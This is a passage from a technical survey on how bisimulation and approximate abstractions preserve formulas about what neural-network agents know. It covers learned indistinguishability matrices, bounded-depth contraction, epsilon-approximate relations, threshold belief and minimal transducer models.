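Another approach is to learn the indistinguishability relation itself. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2026) replaces the relation with a matrix of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pair of states. The truth value of K φ at a state becomes a smooth minimum of the truth value of φ over all states, in which states with a low entry hardly count. To train the matrix, one asserts some formulas and reduces how far each falls short of being true.

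*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) tests this on a simulated warehouse where four boxes can be arranged on eight shelves in 70 ways. Each of four robots sees only some of the shelves. For 28 arrangements, the training data contain each robot's reports of whether it knows that a given shelf is occupied, knows that the shelf is empty, or knows neither.

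Reports of knowledge and reports of ignorance were both necessary, because a relation with no links satisfies every report of knowledge, and one that links everything satisfies every report of ignorance.

The outcome depended on how much structure the matrix had. With one weight per robot and shelf, training in all five runs recovered exactly which shelves each robot sees. The model also correctly answered new questions, such as whether one robot knows that another knows something. When every entry of the matrix was free, the entries for arrangements without reports stayed near their starting values of almost zero, and the robots appeared to know everything in those arrangements. The successful version had an advantage because its structure matched how the data were generated, and a simple hand-built model did equally well.

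Sulc and Naddour prove that the smooth operators bound the exact ones for a given relation matrix, but this does not show that a learned matrix is correct. In their experiments, they measured properties such as reflexivity and transitivity after training but did not enforce them. A clustering has these properties automatically, since sharing a cluster is an equivalence relation.

Another difference is that the matrix is fitted to what robots report about their knowledge, and these reports can be false. In one test, a robot's camera always showed shelf 7 as occupied, so the robot claimed to know it was occupied even when it was empty. The learned relation then failed reflexivity, which correctly indicated a false belief. When Sulc added a penalty for violating the properties of knowledge, the relation looked almost perfectly reflexive and the fault was hard to see. A neural agent's activations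 already determine which states it confuses, so there is no need to infer this from its reports.

### Conditions on knowledge outside neural networks

No published method appears to impose the possibility-set condition on a neural network's activations. One may exist under another name, since several fields study related conditions using different terms.

Such conditions exist for other systems. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) defines a bisimulation between an abstract robot program and a detailed one. This bisimulation must match observational indistinguishability as well as actions. Because the robot has degrees of belief, the main theorem also requires that no detailed state correspond to two abstract ones. Otherwise, the abstract model would count that state's weight twice.

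Control theorists study opacity, the requirement that an observer never learn a secret about the system's state. *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) shows that the standard approximate simulation relation does not preserve opacity and introduces one that does. *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains that relations of this kind make it possible to verify approximate opacity of a continuous system on a finite model. This supports the lesson of the activation 0.21 that the relation must account for what the observer can tell apart as well as match the dynamics.

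### Verifying the network without merging

One can also reason about the network's equations instead of clusters, as Hosseini and colleagues do for agents with recurrent ReLU networks in environments described by piecewise-linear rules. Their method first computes lower and upper bounds for every variable, one step at a time. This is fast, but the bounds may become too loose to settle the question. In that case, the method encodes all the steps exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The bounds still help by showing that some units are always on or always off.

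For formulas about a fixed number of steps, this always gives an answer in principle. For formulas with "always" or "eventually", Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed in every case. Their method tries to prove "always" formulas by finding an inductive invariant, and to refute "eventually" formulas by finding a path that returns to an earlier state.

The tested networks were small. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the method proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole up forever, taking between 5 and 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. With one layer of 32 units, one angle limit took 41 seconds, another took 7,571, and the other two timed out at 10,000. For a simulated moon lander with two layers of 32 units, checking its angle after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with between 1,392 and 2,241 for an earlier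 method. The method replaces the environments' trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs apply to the approximated environments.

These checks cover only temporal formulas, each of which describes a single run, whereas K compares runs. To show that an agent does not know p, we need two runs that end with the same activation, one with p true and the other with p false. A linear program could contain two copies of the system's variables and require the final activations to be equal, or to lie in the same cluster if the clusters have flat boundaries. Since an agent without perfect recall may confuse states at different times, the search would have to try every combination of run lengths up to some limit. An invariant, as described above, could be used to prove that the agent does know p.

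Both extensions seem feasible for networks of the size that Hosseini and colleagues tested, and neither would need a bisimulation. But each nested K adds another set of runs to compare, and each new formula needs a new search, whereas one verified quotient would be enough for all the formulas.

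## What an approximate bisimulation guarantees about knowledge

An approximate bisimulation relaxes part of the exact conditions, and its guarantees about knowledge depend on which part. If two states match for only k steps, they agree on every formula of modal depth at most k. If related states may differ by a distance ε, a formula carries over when its atoms hold with a margin of ε. If the relation fails at a few rare states, it guarantees nothing about the knowledge operator K, though it may guarantee something about what the agent considers highly probable.

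### Matching for a limited number of steps

The modal depth of a formula is the greatest number of knowledge or next-step operators nested inside one another. The atom p has depth 0, K p has depth 1, and AX K p has depth 2. Formulas with AG or common knowledge have no finite depth in this sense, because they depend on states any number of steps away.

Two states are 0-bisimilar if they agree on atoms. They are (k + 1)-bisimilar if they agree on atoms and every step from either one has a corresponding step from the other, with the two resulting states k-bisimilar. In the two-marker game, the defender has to last only k rounds. As Bolander and Burigana recall, states of finite models are k-bisimilar exactly when they agree on all formulas of depth up to k. The proof is the same induction as for exact bisimulation, except that each operator uses up one of the k steps.

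In the six-state example, s1 and s2 are 1-bisimilar. The agent can tell each of them from every other state, and both lead to states where p is true. Clustering 0.1 with 0.2 therefore preserves every formula of depth up to 1. However, s1 and s2 are not 2-bisimilar, because they differ on AX K p, which has depth 2.

Bolander and colleagues find the classes of k-bisimilar states by stopping partition refinement after k rounds, where each round splits the blocks of the previous one. In the six-state example, no block splits after the second round, so states that agree on knowledge formulas up to depth 2 agree on every knowledge formula.

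Depth greater than 1 matters only when a formula involves time or several agents. An agent always knows whether it knows something, so K K p is equivalent to K p, and K ¬K p is equivalent to ¬K p.

### The smallest model for a bounded depth

If only formulas of depth up to k matter, merging all k-bisimilar states is an obvious reduction. The merged model agrees with the original on those formulas, but Bolander and Burigana show that it can be far larger than necessary.

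The improvement applies when we evaluate formulas at one chosen state, the root. Each knowledge operator takes us at most one step further from the root, so in a formula with at most k nested operators, at most k − d are left to evaluate at a state d steps away. We therefore only need to preserve formulas up to depth k − d at that state, whereas merging k-bisimilar states preserves them up to depth k.

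A chain of k steps shows the difference. Suppose p is true at all k + 1 states and the last state has no successor, which their models allow. Any two states differ in how many steps remain before the chain ends, and a formula of depth at most k can express this, so no states merge. But no formula of depth k can distinguish the first state of the chain from a single state with an arrow to itself.

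Bolander and Burigana call k − d the bound of a state. A state x can represent a state y if x's bound is at least as large as y's and the two are bisimilar to the depth of y's bound. We can then delete y and redirect its incoming links to x. x keeps its own outgoing links and, unlike in a merge, does not inherit those of y. Doing this systematically produces the rooted contraction, which has the fewest states of any model that is k-bisimilar to the original at the root. A refined version also has the fewest links.

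The rooted contraction can be exponentially smaller than the model obtained by merging k-bisimilar states. In one of their examples, the states form a binary tree of height k with a different atom at each level, and each leaf also links to a different set of states on the leftmost branch. Evaluating a formula of depth k at the root can reach the leaves but can't follow those extra links. Merging k-bisimilar states leaves all 2^(k+1) − 1 states, while the rooted contraction has only k + 1. For k = 10, the counts are 2,047 and 11.

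The contracted model is reliable only at its root and only for formulas up to depth k. In the six-state example with root s1 and k = 2, the contraction keeps s1, s3 and s4, with bounds 2, 1 and 0. Since a successor of s3 only needs the right atoms, the version with the fewest links may replace the arrow from s3 to itself with an arrow to s1. AX K p is still false at s1, as in the original model. But AX AX K p, which has depth 3, is now true, although in the original model the agent never knows p again after leaving s1.

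The state s4 has no outgoing links in the contraction, so the agent would count as knowing every formula there, including p, which is false at s4. This does not change the truth of depth-2 formulas at s1, but it means the contracted model is no longer an interpreted system. Its knowledge links do not come from shared local states, so we cannot read a clustering of activations from it.

The available depth also shrinks when agents receive information about one another's knowledge. If two models are b-bisimilar and an action whose conditions and effects have depth m takes place in both, the resulting models are guaranteed only to be (b − m)-bisimilar, because determining the action's effect uses up m levels. Bolander and colleagues use this result in their planner.

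For example, the announcement "Bob doesn't know Anne's number" has depth 1, so after three such announcements a guarantee of depth 5 falls to depth 2. The planner abandons a branch when the remaining depth is less than the goal's depth. If it finds no plan, it starts again with a larger bound.

### Matching states within a distance

Coppola and colleagues use clustering and a solver to build approximate bisimulations that relax the atoms condition instead. Related states may be up to ε apart, but steps must still match exactly. Every initial state in either model must also have a related initial state in the other. This matters for K because it ensures that every reachable state has a reachable partner.

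Their systems have no agents, so we have to add the forth and back conditions for indistinguishability. The definition then yields a guarantee for knowledge.

Suppose each atom compares a quantity with a limit, such as "the gap to the car ahead is at least 20 metres". Suppose also that the quantity differs by at most ε between states at most ε apart. Tightening an atom moves its limit by ε to make the atom harder to satisfy. With ε = 0.5, "at least 20" becomes "at least 20.5", and the negated atom "less than 20" becomes "less than 19.5". Before tightening every atom in a formula, we rewrite the formula so that negation applies only to atoms. For instance, "the agent does not know φ" becomes "the agent considers ¬φ possible".

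If the tightened formula is true at an abstract state a, the original formula is true at every concrete state s related to a. For atoms, this follows from the margin. For K φ, let t be any state that the agent cannot tell from s. By the forth condition, t is related to some state b that the agent cannot tell from a. The tightened φ is true at b, so by the induction hypothesis φ is true at t.

If the tightened form of "the agent considers φ possible" is true at a, then the tightened φ is true at some state b that the agent cannot distinguish from a. By the back condition, b is related to some state t that the agent cannot distinguish from s, and φ is true at t. The temporal operators work the same way. Errors do not build up over time because related states stay within ε of each other at every step.

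In the example, let g be the smallest gap among the abstract states that the agent considers possible:

- If g is at least 20.5, the agent knows that the gap is at least 20 metres.
- If g is less than 19.5, it does not know this.
- If g lies between these values, the abstract model does not settle the question.

As with exact merges, the forth condition alone carries over only universal formulas, so we cannot use it to prove ignorance. Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about controllers in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*. If the relation works in only one direction, failing to find a controller for the finite model does not show that the real system has none.

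For clusters of activations, the back condition for knowledge becomes a looser version of the knowledge test. For every activation in a cluster, each environment state in the abstract cluster's possibility set must lie within ε of one that occurs with that activation. The activations no longer need identical possibility sets.

The seemingly simpler rule that the agent cannot distinguish activations within ε of each other does not sort activations into clusters, because closeness is not transitive. In the six-state example with ε = 0.3, activation 0.1 is close to 0.2, and 0.2 is close to 0.5, but 0.1 is not close to 0.5. A clustering must therefore either put 0.1 and 0.5 together or separate a close pair.

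Using closeness itself to define K has a different drawback, which is that the agent can know p without knowing that it knows p. At s1, the agent would consider only s1 and s2 possible, so it would know p. But it would not know p at s2, where it would also consider s3 and s4 possible, so at s1 it would not know that it knows p. Coppola and colleagues avoid this problem because their relation does not have to form a partition.

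For systems with random noise, the bound on distance may hold only on average. Saharsh and colleagues bound the q-th moment of the distance between a noisy system, such as the temperatures in a ten-room building, and a model without noise. For q = 1, this is the average distance. An average of 0.05 still allows a distance of 0.5 or more with probability up to 10 percent. The argument with tightened atoms then does not cover every state that K ranges over.

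### One exception among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 equally likely reachable states share a local state, and p is true at 999 of them. Given that local state, the probability of p is 0.999. But K p is false at all 1,000 states, because the agent cannot rule out the one where p is false.

If an agent cannot distinguish between 1,000 states and p is true at all but one of them, K p is false at every state. If an approximate model omits the exception, K p becomes true at the other 999. The relation between the two models matches 99.9 percent of the original states, but the approximate model gives K p the wrong truth value at every matched state. If a model instead mislabels the atom p at one of the 1,000 states, the truth value of p is wrong only at that state.

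K p still depends on the one exception when there are a million states instead of a thousand. A bound on the total probability of the violations can therefore guarantee the verdict on K p only if the bound is exactly zero and every reachable state has positive probability. Changing the probabilities has no effect on K as long as the same states and steps remain possible, so the agent fails to know p whether the exception has probability 0.001 or 0.999.

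This strictness is sometimes what we want. If p means that a secret is safe, one run in which it leaks is a real failure. In other cases, the exception is a known fault, such as a broken sensor, and the modeler wants to know what the agent knows when nothing is broken. To express this with an exact formula, we add an atom for the fault and check K (p or fault). If the fault is present at the one state where p is false, this formula is true at all 1,000 states. However, this method requires a description of the exceptions, which we don't have when they are just a few unexplained points in a cluster.

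### Belief above a threshold

A more tolerant alternative replaces K φ with B_t φ, which is true when the probability of φ, given the agent's local state, is at least t. With t = 0.99, B_t p is true at all 1,000 states in the example, including the one where p is false, so belief in this sense can be mistaken, unlike knowledge.

The model must now include probabilities as well as possibilities. Suppose the states in the six-state example are equally likely at the start. Then p has probability 1/2 at activation 0.5. One step later, s1 has moved to s3, and this probability has risen to 2/3. An agent without a clock has the same local state at both moments, so the modeler must decide how to weight them.

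When we cluster several activations, the probability of p for the cluster is the average of their probabilities, weighted by how often each activation occurs. For example, if p has probability 0.96 for one activation and 0.90 for another that is equally common, its probability for the cluster is 0.93. The table shows whether the agent believes p at various thresholds.

| Threshold t | Activation with 0.96 | Activation with 0.90 | Cluster with 0.93 | Cluster's verdict |
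|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | yes | yes | yes | right for both |
| 0.92 | yes | no | yes | wrong for the activation with 0.90 |
| 0.95 | yes | no | no | wrong for the activation with 0.96 |
| 0.97 | no | no | no | right for both |

The pooled value is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in the cluster. The cluster's verdict is therefore right for every activation if t is at most the lowest probability or greater than the highest. For any other t, some activations meet the threshold and others don't, so a single verdict must be wrong for at least one of them. If every activation's probability is within δ of the pooled value, the verdict is right for all of them whenever the pooled value is more than δ away from t.

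In the row for 0.92, the agent appears to believe something it doesn't believe, an error that merging cannot cause for K. The error may be large for a rare activation. Suppose 99 percent of a cluster's visits have an activation that occurs only with p, and the other 1 percent have one that never occurs with p. The pooled probability is 0.99, so at t = 0.95 the agent seems to believe p even where p is certainly false.

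We could rule this out by giving the cluster the lowest probability among its activations instead of the average. If that probability is at least t, the agent believes p at every activation in the cluster. But estimating the lowest probability requires enough data for each activation separately, and real-valued activations rarely repeat.

Beliefs above a threshold also do not combine the way knowledge does. In the example with 1,000 equally likely states, the agent believes with probability 0.999 that any given state is not the present one. The probability that all these beliefs are true is 0, since one of the states must be the present one. So B_t φ and B_t ψ do not together imply B_t (φ and ψ), and checking the parts of a requirement separately may not be enough.

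### Beliefs about beliefs

Nesting can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the two activations belong to agent b, and p now has probability 0.951 at one and 0.947 at the other. At t = 0.95, b believes p only at the first. In some local state, agent a gives probability 0.9 to b having the first activation and 0.1 to the second. So a gives probability 0.9 to "b believes p", and the formula B_0.8 B_0.95 p is true, where the outer operator is for a and the inner one is for b.

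If the two activations are equally common overall, pooling them changes b's probability for p by 0.002, to 0.949. As a result, b now does not believe p at either activation, and the probability that a gives to "b believes p" falls from 0.9 to 0.

The jump comes from the threshold, which turns a probability into a yes or no. By contrast, the probability that a expects b to give to p only changes from 0.9506 to 0.949 after pooling. Such averages change by no more than the error in the numbers that go into them. A verdict on nested belief is safe only if the probability at every level is far enough from its threshold. This must hold for b at each of b's local states that a considers possible, and also for a.

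### A bound on lost reward

*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) gives error bounds for approximate merging, though not for the knowledge operator K. Nixon studies an agent that receives observations but never sees the environment's state directly. The method merges observation histories that lead to similar expectations about future observations.

To compare two histories of equal length, we let the same controller, a rule with limited memory for choosing actions, act after each of them. This gives two probability distributions over future observations. The distance between the histories is the largest Wasserstein distance between these distributions for any controller in a chosen family. If we merge only histories that are at most ε apart, the expected total reward over T steps changes by at most

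L_R × T × ε

for every controller in the family. The constant L_R limits how much the expected reward can differ between two histories, relative to the distance between them.

This bound is useful if rewards depend on what the agent observes, but it can be worthless if they depend on something hidden. In the Tiger problem, a standard test, a tiger is hidden behind one of two doors. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door, and −100 for opening the other. Nixon sets L_R at 110, the difference between the best and worst rewards, and describes the resulting bound as vacuous. With four steps and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an error of 44, while the best controller's expected total reward in the corresponding experiment is −4.

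With ε = 0, the quotient preserves the expected value of every objective that depends only on the record of observations and actions. Nixon confirmed this on Tiger for up to ten steps. The quotient grouped 2,047 histories into 1,024 classes, and the chosen controller lost no value. The computation took about 1,200 seconds with the quotient and 1.1 seconds without it, so the quotient had no practical benefit at this size.

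Even the exact result does not guarantee that the quotient preserves knowledge. Suppose a lamp shows red if p is true and green if p is false, and the agent sees only a blank screen afterwards. The histories "red" and "green" lead to the same future observations, so the quotient merges them. But an agent that remembers its history knows p after "red" and ¬p after "green". If a reward depended on p, the two histories would have different expected rewards at distance zero, so no finite L_R would satisfy the definition.

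When ε is greater than 0, a further problem is that the bound applies to an average. A rare history in which the agent is wrong about p has little effect on expected reward, but it can change the truth value of K p at many states.

### When similar behaviour has similar minimal models

Two networks trained on slightly different data may behave almost identically. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether the minimal models of such systems must also be similar. If not, a small error in the data could lead to a completely different finite model.

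The models are transducers, machines with hidden states that receive an action at each step, emit an output and change state, possibly at random. Cifuentes compares two transducers by mapping the states of one onto those of the other. The map has error δ if the two transducers' probabilities for any event involving the output and the mapped next state differ by at most δ. Their initial distributions must also agree to within δ.

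If the one-step error is δ, the distributions over output sequences may differ by (n + 1)δ after n steps, so an error of 0.001 can become 0.1 after 99 steps. The approximate bisimulations of Coppola and colleagues avoid this buildup because they bound the distance at every step in advance.

For ordinary transducers, the answer to Cifuentes's question is no. One example is a system that first emits a marker and then repeats the result of one fair coin toss forever, whatever the actions. A machine with three states can toss the coin at the first step and store the result. A second machine tosses two coins at the first step, and the next action determines which one it reads. Both machines produce outputs with the same probabilities.

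But suppose the second machine's coins show 0 and 1. One action then produces 0 and the other produces 1, which no state of the first machine does. Cifuentes proves that, for any error below 1, no transducer with exactly this behaviour can serve as a common approximate minimum for all the others. For errors below 1/2, this holds even if transducers with only approximately this behaviour are allowed.

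For linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose steps are linear maps, close behaviours guarantee an approximate map between minimal models. Suppose behaviour A has a minimal linear model with finitely many dimensions. If behaviour B differs from A by at most a small enough ε, B's minimal linear model maps onto A's with error at most 2Γε, where Γ depends on A and the chosen coordinates. This result might suit networks, since their activations are also vectors, but Cifuentes reports no experiment that has found such a model inside one.

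Predictive transducers most closely resemble the finite models in which each state stands for a class of histories. A predictive transducer's current state adds no information about future outputs beyond what the history provides. Each behaviour has a unique minimal predictive model, with one state for each set of histories that lead to the same predictions.

The minimal model can change abruptly when the behaviour changes only slightly. Cifuentes constructs a sequence of behaviours at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from a fixed behaviour, yet any map from one of their minimal models to the fixed behaviour's minimal model has error at least 1/2. This happens because two systems can behave very differently after an unlikely history. Such a history hardly affects the distance between the overall behaviours, but the minimal model still needs a state for it.

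A stricter distance avoids the problem. It compares predictions after every possible history, however unlikely, and equals 1 if the two systems have different possible histories. Let Δ be the smallest difference between the predictions of any two distinct states in the original minimal model. If the new behaviour is within ε of the original under this distance, and ε is less than both 1 and Δ/2, then the new minimal model maps onto the original with error at most ε.

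By the triangle inequality, if two histories lead to the same state in the new model, their predictions in the original differ by at most 2ε. Since this is less than Δ, they also lead to the same state in the original. In one of Cifuentes's examples, a three-state process with Δ = 1/6, the result applies to changes smaller than 1/12.

The stricter distance treats rare histories much as K does. Its definition implies that if the distance is less than 1, the same outputs are possible after each history in both systems. An observer that remembers all actions and outputs can therefore rule out the same future outputs in both.

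Cifuentes's theorem does not cover K for a neural agent. Its states group histories by the outputs they predict, and it includes neither hidden facts such as p nor a relation for what an agent can tell apart. A network that keeps only its activations may lose part of its history, including a part that determined whether p is true. Extending the result to K would also require showing which histories lead to the same activation and which environment states remain possible after those histories.
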